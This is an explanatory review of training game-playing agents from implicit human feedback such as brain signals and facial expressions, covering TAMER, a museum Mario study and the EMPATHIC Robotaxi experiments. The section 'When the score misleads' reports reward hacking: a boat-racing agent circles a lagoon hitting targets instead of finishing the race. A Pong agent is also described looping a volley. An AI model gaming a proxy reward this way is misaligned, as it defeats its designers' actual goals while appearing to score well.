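# Training game-playing agents from implicit human reactions instead of explicit rewards

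## Game scores, deliberate feedback and reactions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Games are often used to test it because they usually have a score that can serve as the reward. A smaller line of research is about whether an agent can learn from people who have not set out to grade it. For example, a spectator may frown at a bad move, or the electrical activity of her brain may change briefly when she notices a mistake. A trainer may stay silent, or a fellow player may undo what the agent has just done. Researchers call such signals implicit feedback and have tested their use mostly in simple games and sometimes with robots.

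### One small game

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) built a game called Catch for their experiments in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*. It is simple enough to show all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. An egg appears in a random column of a ten-by-ten grid and falls one square per turn, while the agent steers a cart to catch it. The state is whatever matters at a given moment, here the positions of the egg and cart. The action is what the agent does next, which can be to move left, move right or stay put. The designer could set the reward at 1 for a caught egg and 0 on every other turn. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. With this reward, "move towards the egg's column" is a good policy.

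The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards with later ones counting for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the standard formula:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

Here s and a are the state and action at each turn, R is the reward and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a catch on this turn is worth 1 and a catch two turns later is worth 0.81.

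A Q-value is the return the agent expects from taking a given action in a given state. Suppose the egg lands in three turns and the cart is two columns to the right of it. Moving left still allows a catch on the third turn, and so does staying put, because two turns remain to cover two columns. With good play afterwards, both moves have a Q-value of 0.81. Moving right leaves three columns to cover in two turns, so its Q-value is 0. The immediate reward is zero for all three moves.

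The agent has to learn these numbers for itself. In one common family of methods, it starts with rough guesses. After each move, it shifts its estimate for that move towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the best move available next. The first time the cart catches an egg, only the last move before the catch gains value. Over later games the value spreads back to earlier moves one step at a time, which is slow when rewards are rare. A spectator, however, can see at once that the cart has set off the wrong way, two turns before the mistake affects the score.

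### When the score misleads

A designer who specifies a reward function in advance (a written reward) may specify the wrong thing, which is a worse problem than slowness. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing.

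The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to meet them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but its score, the measure it had been given, was on average about 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The boat is still the stock example of reward hacking. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) opened a talk with it, then defined reward hacking as when an agent pursues a proxy reward within some distribution of behaviours and does worse at the true objective outside that distribution. The boat seems to fit, because hitting more targets probably does go with a better race among players who are actually racing, but it doesn't in the lagoon.

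### Asking people

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human evaluation might have stopped the boat from going round in circles. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives practical objections to having a person reward every move with a number: the effort is too great, learning stalls while the agent waits for an answer, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for agents to learn more from fewer judgements. In TAMER, a method from 2009, the agent learns to predict a trainer's button presses and picks the action it predicts will please the trainer most.

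Button presses are explicit feedback, evaluation that a person gives on purpose. So are choices between video clips, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used to train agents on seven Atari games. Three processes ran side by side. The agent played, trying to maximise a reward predicted by a neural network. The system picked pairs of clips of this play, each one to two seconds long, and a contractor marked which was better, or that they were equal, or that she could not tell. The network then adjusted its predictions to fit the choices so far, using the rule

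P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. If the sums are 2 and 1, the network expects people to choose the first clip about 73 percent of the time. When they choose the second more often than that, training moves the two sums closer together or reverses them. The agent never saw the game's score, which the researchers kept for measuring the result.

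With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games, though each result with human labels rests on a single training run. On Qbert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, a driving game, it did better than a comparable agent trained on the real score. Overtaking is hard to discover by random exploration, and the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing another car. The learned reward could also go wrong. In a test with computer-generated comparisons, all gathered at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

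Comparisons have since become so common in training language models that people often treat "learning from human feedback" and "learning from preferences" as the same thing, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. Comparisons still require the trainer's attention. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Li (2024) adds in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* that explicit methods tire trainers over long sessions, and that implicit methods reduce the trainer's effort by requiring more of the agent.

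Metz and colleagues explain that deliberate feedback and reactions both begin with a measurement that must be translated into a reward. This is trivial for a button press, which already is the value, but a facial expression requires a statistical model, usually called a decoder, which makes mistakes.

### What "implicit" covers

The distinction between explicit and implicit feedback comes from research on search systems. In that field, according to *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018), feedback is implicit when people judge what is relevant in order to complete their own task, perhaps without knowing that the system will use their judgement. Research on agents uses "implicit" more broadly, for at least four different things.

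People's ordinary behaviour is the closest to the original meaning of implicit feedback. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model reviews its past exchanges with users who were only trying to finish a task, and classifies what they said after each of its actions. A correction counts against the model's previous action, and moving on to the next stage counts in its favour.

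Other researchers use "implicit feedback" to mean spontaneous reactions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, apply the term to facial expressions, tone of voice, gestures and other evaluative signals that people naturally give without aiming to communicate. An earlier study of people teaching a robot by demonstration, *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016), recorded smiles and nods when the robot behaved correctly, and frowns and averted eyes when it did not. But some participants were far more expressive than others, and some reactions did not match the robot's behaviour.

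Some studies record bodily signals that an observer couldn't see. Xu and colleagues had people silently watch an agent play while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). They looked for error-related potentials, brief changes in brain activity when a person notices an error. These responses are involuntary, as *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) points out, so the agent can collect them without interrupting its task. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) instead used infrared light to measure blood flow in the front of the brain.

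Brain signals often supplement a written reward rather than replace it. Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the task's own to speed up learning, and in its simplest form the agent learns from the sum of the two. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes an experiment of this type with decoders fitted to twelve people. For nearly all of them, the agent learned faster than it did from a sparse written reward alone, even when the decoder was only moderately accurate. A noisy signal can therefore be useful, at least when the agent also receives a correct reward.

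Silence differs from the other signals because the person is deliberately training the agent, and the information comes from the feedback she doesn't give. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) use dog training as their model in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*. Many trainers give treats often and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat can infer that it did the wrong thing. If a trainer only punishes, silence means that the dog did the right thing. Metz and colleagues note that an agent can interpret a lack of response as agreement, which is correct for the second kind of trainer but not the first.

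The boundary between implicit and explicit feedback is not settled. Metz and colleagues count a spoken complaint as implicit because a program has to interpret it, and they say that implicit feedback need not be unconscious. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* counts natural language as explicit because the speaker means it as feedback. The two criteria, whether the person intends to evaluate and whether the signal needs decoding, usually give the same classification, but they conflict in one important group of studies. Cui and colleagues point out that several earlier experiments on learning from faces told participants to teach the agent with their expressions, and Santaniello and colleagues make the same complaint about methods that have people consciously adjust their faces or gestures. A posed smile needs decoding, but it is as deliberate as a button press, so success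 with posed smiles does not show that an agent could learn from unprompted expressions.

### A reward the agent cannot see

Cui and colleagues formally defined the problem of learning from implicit feedback. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A and a reward function R. It also has a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution d₀ over starting states, and the discount factor γ. In Catch, T is the rule that the egg falls one square while the cart moves as directed, and d₀ is the random choice of column.

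The reward R is then replaced by Rᴴ, a human H's view of what is good in the task. The agent never observes the values of Rᴴ. Instead, it receives a stream of observations from a set Xᴴ, such as video of the person's face, which arrive on their own schedule rather than once per move. An observation function, Ξ (the Greek capital xi), gives the probability of each observation, given the hidden reward and what has happened in the task so far. The state must include both the game and anything about the person or her surroundings that affects her reactions. The agent still aims to maximize its return, now calculated from Rᴴ.

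The agent may see the whole game but not know what the person counts as winning, much as a card player must act without seeing the other hands. The agent can keep a belief about this, such as a probability for each reward function the person might have, and act on the most likely one.

Suppose an agent playing Catch assigns equal probability to a spectator wanting the eggs caught or smashed. Suppose people grimace 40 percent of the time after something they dislike and 10 percent of the time after something they like. The cart catches an egg and the spectator grimaces. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants the eggs smashed is now 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80 percent. A grimace at a second catch, if independent of the first, raises this to about 94 percent.

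This inference depends on the 40 and the 10, which are the agent's version of Ξ. If they were swapped, the same two grimaces would lead to the opposite conclusion, and if they were equal, the agent would learn nothing. The agent can't work them out from the grimaces alone, because a spectator who loves catches and grimaces with excitement leaves the same record as one who hates them and grimaces in annoyance. Someone has to supply the mapping from reward to reaction, or the agent has to learn it using further information. Cui and colleagues learn it from people whose pay depends on a score the researchers know.

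Assuming what a reaction means is risky, even when the meaning looks obvious. When Cui and colleagues annotated recordings of 17 people watching an agent play, smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with either good or bad events. Several earlier studies had treated a smile as approval.

The mapping between reward and reactions may also drift. Cui and colleagues treat the reward Rᴴ as fixed but let reactions change with the person's understanding of the task and the agent. A spectator who has watched the cart drop ten eggs may not wince at the eleventh, though she still wants it caught just as much. When she does wince, the agent has to work out which action or event the reaction refers to, a problem known as credit assignment. People react late, and sometimes early because they can see what is coming. A wince as the egg hits the floor may refer to a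 step the cart took two turns before.

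## Reading a trainer's face in Infinite Mario

Reactions come late even when a trainer gives them deliberately by pressing a button. TAMER, in which an agent picks the action it predicts will please its trainer most, handles this delay simply, but trainers soon stop pressing the button. Researchers tested whether a camera pointed at the trainer's face could supply the missing feedback. Several hundred visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam taught a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros.

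### How TAMER learns from a button

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER, which is designed for trainers who can judge how well an agent is doing but may not know how to program. The trainer watches the agent play and presses one key to approve or another to disapprove. The agent doesn't receive the game's score. It keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts the feedback h the trainer would give for action a in state s. On each turn, it takes the available action with the highest predicted feedback. When the trainer presses a key, the agent adjusts the model to reduce the difference between h and its prediction. When the trainer presses nothing, the agent leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have looked away or left.

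Unlike a Q-value, Ĥ does not add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer, like the spectator in Catch, has already considered a move's consequences when she presses a key, so the agent only has to learn to predict her labels. It usually doesn't need to try random moves either. If she keeps punishing an action, its predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another action, and the agent tries that one instead.

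In Tetris, Knox and Stone's agent placed less than one piece per second, so a trainer could judge each placement before the next. Mountain Car is faster. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to climb out, and the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds. By the time a person has reacted, the agent has already done something else. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for a key press among several recent steps. They assume a probability distribution f for the trainer's delay and give each step a credit equal to the probability that she was reacting to it:

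c = ∫ f(x) dx

Here x is the time before the key press, and the integral runs from the start to the end of the step. For Mountain Car, they assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely, so f is 2.5 per second inside that range and 0 outside it.

Suppose the trainer presses the approval key, so that h = 1, just as a step ends. The most recent step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it overlaps the range of possible reaction times for 0.1 seconds, so its credit is 0.1 × 2.5, or 0.25. The two steps before that each overlap for the full 0.15 seconds and get 0.375.

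| Step (seconds before the press) | Credit | Old prediction | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.03 |

The old predictions in this example are invented. Their sum, weighted by credit, is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.2. The trainer gave 1, so the error is 0.8. If the agent corrects a tenth of the error at a time, each step's prediction rises by 0.08 times that step's credit. This assumes that the four steps share no features. In practice they share some, such as the car's position and speed, so changing one prediction affects the others. Some credit goes to the wrong action, but over many presses the actions that regularly come before approval should collect the most.

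TAMER's Tetris agents, trained by nine people, were clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods of the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and made no progress in the first 500.

### Why trainers stop pressing

Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues later put a Tetris agent online and invited people to train it as often as they liked for a week. All 16 trainers with the standard interface had stopped by the time their agents had placed about 2,800 pieces.

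Knox and Stone's trainers said they stopped giving feedback because they didn't think they could make the agent play any better. The usual explanation is that people get tired of pressing keys. The difference matters for reading faces, because a tired trainer may still wince at a bad move, while one who thinks the job is finished may not be watching.

More feedback may not make a better agent, either. Li and colleagues showed a second group of trainers a bar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move. These trainers gave nearly five times as much feedback as the standard group, but their agents ended up clearing an average of 645 lines per game, compared with 927 for the standard group. With so few trainers, the difference in lines could be due to chance. Li and colleagues suspect that the trainers focused on lowering the uncertainty shown in the chart instead of teaching the agent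 to play Tetris well.

In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tried to attract feedback by making the agent play worse whenever its trainer went quiet. This seemed to draw slightly more feedback from trainers who had taught their agents to play reasonably well. Across all trainers, however, these agents learned less than those that always chose the move they rated highest. Either the extra feedback was about moves that no good player would consider, or the trainers were annoyed and judged less carefully.

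Facial expressions are still an attractive source of feedback because trainers make them anyway, even while busy with something else. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a doctoral student at Yale, says that robot learning typically relies on a teacher whose only task is to give explicit feedback, for example with "good job" and "bad job" buttons.

### Training Mario in a museum

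Several members of the team behind the online Tetris experiment also worked on the museum study, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020). It used Infinite Mario, a research version of Super Mario Bros. in which the player runs to the right as fast as possible and collects points on the way. The player earns 100 points for finishing a level and 1 for each coin or dead monster, and loses 10 for dying and 0.01 for every time step. As before, the TAMER agent learned only from its trainer, and the researchers used the score to measure the result.

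Before the experiment, the lead researcher trained the agent ten times on the easiest level. It reached about 120 points after 12 games. A standard reinforcement learning agent that learns from the score needs about 500 games to do as well. This speed mattered because each visitor would have only 15 minutes.

The experiment took place at the NEMO science museum with 561 visitors aged 6 to 72. They came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends, and each person trained their own agent at a separate table with a camera on the screen. The researchers excluded 63 people, leaving 498. Most of those excluded had misunderstood the instructions, pressed the keys at random or interrupted their relatives.

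Every trainer had the two keys. The researchers told some trainers that the agent would also learn from their faces, with a happy expression counting as positive feedback and a sad one as negative. They separately varied whether trainers saw a leaderboard, which made four conditions. The leaderboard showed the first names, scores and ranks of everyone in the trainer's group, so a child could compare her agent's score with her grandfather's.

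The researchers did not tell people the truth about how their faces would be used. Only the key presses trained the agents during the sessions, because reading expressions accurately and in real time was too difficult in a museum. The cameras collected data for later use.

In all four conditions, key presses became more frequent at first and then fell off sharply, as they had in Tetris. People who believed that their faces counted pressed the keys about as often as those who didn't. The researchers had expected the extra task to distract them and produce worse agents. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), the first report on the experiment, described such an effect among female trainers, especially girls under 13. This finding is worth checking in another experiment, since dividing participants by age and sex creates many chances to find a difference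 in some group. The leaderboard improved the agents' performance and helped the best trainers most.

### From video to feedback

Li and colleagues first measured how much trainers' faces moved. They tracked 512 points on each face in the second before and the second after every key press. They excluded 31 people whose videos were unusable, for example because they were talking or chewing gum. Trainers who had been asked to use their faces moved their mouths more, presumably because they were exaggerating. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face and may have had a larger effect than the instruction.

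The researchers then built a decoder to predict from the video which key a trainer had pressed. They cut out a two-second clip around each of about 207,000 key presses and used the key pressed as the correct answer for that clip. Software adjusted every frame to the same frontal face shape and removed the colour, so that head position and face shape would matter less. One neural network summarised each frame as a list of numbers. A second network, designed for sequences, used the changes in those numbers to classify the clip as positive or negative.

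To test the decoder, the researchers divided the data into five parts, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this so that each part was used once for testing. No one appeared in both the training and the test data, so the decoder was always tested on new faces. The researchers compared its results with random guesses made in proportion to how common each key was.

| Told to use their faces | Leaderboard | Usable participants | Decoder accuracy | Random guessing |
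|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 109 | 66% | 50% |
| Yes | No | 100 | 70% | 51% |
| No | Yes | 135 | 73% | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | 154 | 78% | 51% |

The first row comes closest to how people would normally train an agent, and the decoder got about one press in three wrong in that condition. The best result, 78 percent, comes from people who had been told to be expressive and were competing with their families. This is weak evidence about implicit feedback because many of their expressions were probably posed.

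The third row is more encouraging because competition alone made faces easier to read than the instruction alone did, even though nobody in the competition group had been asked to perform. People may be more expressive when they care about the result. However, they were still teaching, and each clip shows someone giving feedback. Each clip also includes a full second after the key press. An agent that used such clips live would have to wait for the expression to end, and Mario might have fallen into a pit by then.

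### Replaying the sessions

Li and colleagues trained a new agent on the recorded sessions, replacing each of the trainers' keypresses with the decoder's guess. They thought that having an agent learn from faces while people watched it play would take too many resources when so many problems remained unsolved. After every 200 time steps, they froze the agent's policy and tested it on 20 games.

They compared this agent with three others, trained on the same sessions with different feedback. One learned from the original key presses, with feedback strength that depended on the number of presses and how TAMER divided the credit. Another learned only from whether the feedback was positive or negative, which is what a perfect decoder would provide. The last learned from random feedback.

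In three of the four conditions, the decoder's guesses were only slightly better than random feedback. In the condition with both the instruction and the leaderboard, the agent trained on guesses scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 for the agent trained on perfect positive or negative labels. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from facial expressions alone, which seems right, though this agent didn't learn much. Finishing a level is worth 100 points, so even the agent with perfect labels probably failed to finish a level in most of its games.

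It is a little surprising that an increase from 73 to 78 percent accuracy would make such a difference. The conditions also differed in their trainers and recorded sessions. Li and colleagues point out that the timing of the decoder's correct predictions matters too.

In every condition, even with the original key presses, scores rose quickly and then fell. The researchers had noticed that trainers began by teaching Mario to run right, which was easy, and then moved on to more ambitious lessons, such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earn no points, and Mario had to stop or turn back to collect them, so he partly unlearned the running that finishes levels. The trainers' hidden reward had diverged from the game's score, so an agent could appear to get worse while learning exactly what its trainer wanted. The agents trained on the original key presses later recovered, but those trained with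 only positive or negative labels did not. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that a decoder should estimate the strength of the feedback as well as its sign.

In a replay, the trainer also can't respond to the agent being trained, because the recorded faces are reactions to an agent that was learning from key presses. If an agent trained on misread faces had started jumping into pits, a live trainer could have looked unhappy each time, and the agent might have corrected itself. But she might also have laughed, which the decoder could have taken for approval. We can't learn from a replay which would happen more often.

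The most serious limitation is that the experiment used only clips from around key presses, so the decoder never had to determine whether an expression was feedback at all. A camera that runs all the time will also record a trainer smiling at her brother or frowning at a noise, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent. The original motive for reading faces was to keep learning after the trainer stopped pressing keys, but the experiment doesn't show whether faces are informative during long stretches without key presses.

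### Deciding in advance what a smile means

In the museum study, the decoder learned what expressions meant from the keys people pressed. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a simpler method in *DQN-TAMER*, assigning each expression a value in advance. A happy face was worth +1, and an angry, contemptuous, disgusted, fearful or sad one was worth −1.

Most of their work was about how to combine a trainer's feedback with a written reward. Their agent has two parts. One is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values from the game's own reward. The other predicts the trainer's feedback and comes from Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, a version of TAMER that uses a deep neural network. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of

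α_q Q(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a),

where the two α's say how much each part counts. Both begin at 1, but α_h is multiplied by 0.9999 at every step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps. The trainer guides the agent while it knows little about the game, and her influence fades as it gathers experience of the real reward. This suits a trainer who is going to lose interest anyway.

Arakawa and colleagues tested the method in two small games. In Maze, the agent had to find a goal on an eight-by-eight grid, and in Taxi it had to collect a passenger and drive to a destination. The trainers were computer programs that gave positive feedback when the agent got closer to its target and negative feedback otherwise. To imitate human trainers, the researchers made the programs skip feedback on some moves, delay it by up to two steps and, in some experiments, stop giving it permanently after 30 games.

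The combined agent did best in these tests. Reward shaping by simple addition helped when the feedback was immediate, but with delays it was no better than ignoring the trainer. Deep TAMER did especially badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once the trainer left because it had nothing else to learn from. These results are a good reason to keep the two kinds of reward separate, but the trainers were simulated and showed no facial expressions, so the results are not evidence about learning from faces.

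Arakawa and colleagues used facial expressions only in a final demonstration with a small robot car. A person watched the car find its way through a physical maze while a camera and a ready-made classifier turned the person's expressions into feedback. The classifier confused positive and negative feedback about 15 percent of the time, but the researchers report that the car still learned well. They give no comparison with a car that ignored the person's face, and DQN-TAMER also learns from the task's own reward, so it is hard to know how much the expressions contributed.

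The 15 percent is also not comparable with the error rates from the museum. It measures how often the classifier misread an expression, not how often a correctly read smile had nothing to do with what the car had just done. A fixed mapping is most likely to fail when the smile is unrelated. Cui and colleagues, who had found smiles to be ambiguous, instead learned what reactions mean from people who had not been asked to teach.

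An agent can also learn what one person's facial expressions mean during training. Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016) tested this in *Face valuing*, using a simulated task modelled on an artificial hand that had to choose the right grip for an object. The user had a single button, which gave a reward of −5 and returned the hand to its starting position. The agent tracked 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth and learned which configurations usually preceded a button press. Nobody told it that a smile was good, so a user who always scowled when satisfied could in principle have trained it just as well.

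In the hardest version, all 15 objects were new. The agent that watched the user's face needed an average of 137.4 button presses, or about nine per object, while an agent without the camera needed 623.6, or about 42 per object. This large reduction comes from only five runs with one experienced user, whom the researchers had asked to be as expressive as possible. The agent without the camera was also at a disadvantage because it identified objects only by label and could not apply what it had learned to new ones. With only two grips to choose from, it did better than the agent with the camera.

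The agent with the camera kept changing its grip until the user made what Veeriah and colleagues call a "go ahead" expression, and then it moved forward. This strategy works even for objects the agent has never encountered. But the agent's only input was the user's face, so it had not learned which grip fits which object and could not have chosen the right one if the user had looked away.

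## Learning from spectators' faces in Robotaxi

The people who trained Mario, a robot car and an artificial hand in these studies knew that they were teaching. Cui and colleagues instead wanted an agent to learn from people who were only watching. Spectators press no keys, so a decoder needs other evidence of what their expressions mean. The researchers therefore paid each spectator according to the agent's score. If a crash costs a spectator five dollars, they can assume without asking that she dislikes crashes.

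The EMPATHIC method has two stages. In the first, people watch an agent do a task whose reward the researchers know, and a neural network learns to predict the reward from their reactions. In the second, a person watches an agent that has no access to the reward, and the agent uses the network's predictions to infer what the person wants. The network receives only the person's reactions and no information about the game, so in principle researchers can train it on one task and use it on another.

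### A bus that earns money for its audience

In Robotaxi, a yellow bus moves around an eight-by-eight grid. At each step, it goes straight, turns left or turns right. The grid starts with two passengers, two roadblocks and two parked cars. Picking up a passenger gives a reward of +6, hitting a roadblock gives −1 and hitting a parked car gives −5. All other moves give 0. An object disappears when the bus reaches it, and another of the same type appears on a random free square two steps later.

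During the first stage, the bus picked one of the three types of object at random, drove to one of that type by the shortest route and then picked again, without trying to earn as much as possible. On every turn, it also had a 10 percent chance of picking again early. The researchers guessed that people would react more to a bus that usually seemed to have a plan but sometimes changed course.

Each observer received $12 in poker chips and spent all of it leasing a bus for three sessions at $4 each, so her earnings depended on how well the bus did. She earned $6 for every passenger and lost $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car. The researchers added or removed chips after each session, and at the end she exchanged what was left for a gift card. Before watching, she drove the bus herself in a practice session to learn the rules. She also chose which vehicle to lease before each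 session. The choice affected only the vehicle's appearance, but the researchers hoped it would make her care more about the result.

The instructions told observers that the researchers would record their reactions "for research purposes", but did not ask them to react or say that an agent might learn from the recordings. Their reactions were therefore much closer to spontaneous behaviour than those in the museum experiment, although a person who knows she is being recorded may still exaggerate or suppress her reactions. Watching in an isolated room probably made the observers less expressive, because people show more social signals when an experimenter is present, as *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) points out.

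Paying observers according to the reward doesn't guarantee that their reactions will match it. An observer might laugh when the bus hits a parked car, even though the crash has just cost her $5. The decoder can still work if reactions to gains and losses differ often enough for a network to learn the pattern.

Seventeen people watched three sessions each. Most were computer science students, and their average age was 20. Cui and colleagues warn that a decoder may work less well for groups who are poorly represented in its training data. Because this decoder's training data came mostly from computer science students, those groups would include nearly everyone else.

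### What people could read in the recordings

Before relying on a network, the six researchers checked whether they could infer the rewards from observers' faces themselves. Each researcher watched part of one session from every observer, with the recording of the observer's face alongside the game. Coloured squares hid what the objects were, and the researcher then ranked the three colours from most to least rewarding.

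Kendall's rank correlation was used to score each ranking by comparing every pair of objects. It is 1 if all the pairs are in the right order and −1 if they are all reversed. Three objects make three pairs, so a ranking with one pair in the wrong order scores 1/3. Random guesses average 0.

The six researchers averaged 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.078). The best researcher scored 0.569, or about 78 percent of pairs, which was significant even after correcting for testing six people. The worst did slightly worse than guessing. So the faces contain information about the reward, but even people who had designed the experiment mostly struggled to use it.

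Two of the researchers then went through the recordings without seeing the game and marked seven gestures: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Frowns tended to follow losses and nods gains, most often by about a second and a half. They learned little from smiles, and reactions to losing $1 and $5 looked much alike. Reactions began anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it.

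### From video to a guess about the reward

The decoder starts with OpenFace, a free program that measures faces in video. At 30 frames per second, OpenFace estimates which facial muscles are active and how strongly, along with the position and angle of the head. Nods and shakes are hard to detect from a single head position, so the researchers subtracted the head's recent average position and used a Fourier transform to measure how much the head moved at different frequencies over the last 50 frames. They then combined neighbouring frames by keeping the highest value of each measurement, which preserves brief movements that an average would hide.

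A neural network takes 13 of these combined frames, one from the moment of the event and 12 from after it, and gives a probability for each of the three rewards. The researchers used an automatic search to choose this window, and the best one it found included no frames from before the event, despite the early reactions. Waiting for the later frames delays each prediction, but this matters less than it would for Mario because the agent is learning what a passenger is worth and doesn't need the prediction before its next turn.

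Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. This loss has three parts:

- The first part grows as the network gives less probability to the reward that the bus actually received.
- The second does the same after merging −1 and −5 into a single "negative" category, and it counts double. Mistaking a gain for a loss is therefore worse than mistaking one loss for another.
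- The third measures how badly the network predicts the gestures that the two researchers marked by hand. The agent never uses these predictions, but having to make them pushes the network to pay attention to frowns and nods, which helps when there are so few recordings.

The network trained only on moments when the bus had hit something, so it had to classify which of three events had caused an expression, but not whether the expression was a reaction to the bus at all. The museum decoder had a similar advantage.

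Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other things from the faces, including the Q-value of each move and whether the move was the best available. None of these models did better than always predicting the average. The researchers suspect this is because an observer's face changes little from one turn to the next, while the correct answer may change completely. Events with a reward are usually further apart, so the facial data around each one is easier to distinguish.

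This failure removes one of the main advantages of a human spectator, who can spot a bad move before it does any harm. The Robotaxi decoder could only recognise reactions to the result, so the agent still has to work out which moves lead to good results. In Robotaxi it can do so by planning, because it already has a model of how the bus moves.

### Updating beliefs about six rankings

In the second stage, the agent knows that one type of object is worth +6, another −1 and the third −5, but it doesn't know which is which. There are six possible rankings, and at first it gives them equal probability. After each event it applies the rule

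P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m),

where m is a ranking, q is the event and x is the observer's reaction. In practice, the agent multiplies the probability of each ranking by the decoder's probability for the reward that this ranking gives to the object. It then rescales the six results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the bus hits a parked car. The decoder uses the observer's face to assign probabilities of 0.2 to +6, 0.3 to −1 and 0.5 to −5. The bus then picks up a passenger, and the decoder assigns 0.6 to +6 and 0.2 to each loss. These numbers are invented, but the agent would make the same calculation.

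| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | At the start | After the car | After the passenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 42% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 25% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 17% | 25% | 14% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 17% | 10% | 6% |

After two uncertain readings, the correct ranking is the most probable, at 42 percent. The two rankings that put passengers first have a combined probability of about 67 percent. The agent acts on the most probable ranking, so it would now drive towards passengers and avoid parked cars.

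The earlier example of the grimacing spectator used the probability of a reaction given how the person felt about the event, whereas this rule uses the decoder's estimate of the reverse, the probability of a reward given the reaction. Substituting one for the other is safe if the three rewards are about equally common in the training data. Otherwise the decoder would lean towards the most common reward regardless of the observer's expression. The three rewards should have been fairly balanced, because the bus in the first stage chose among the three types of object with equal probability.

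Combining many readings cancels out random errors but not consistent ones. If an observer laughs at every crash and the decoder reads laughter as a gain, each crash makes the agent more confident in the wrong ranking. The result also depends on the agent's starting beliefs. The researchers tried six with recorded reactions, and the agent recovered the true ranking from four of them. The hardest to correct was a 90 percent belief in the ranking that puts passengers first but swaps the two losses. One would expect this if reactions to the two losses look alike.

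### Old faces, new faces and a robot arm

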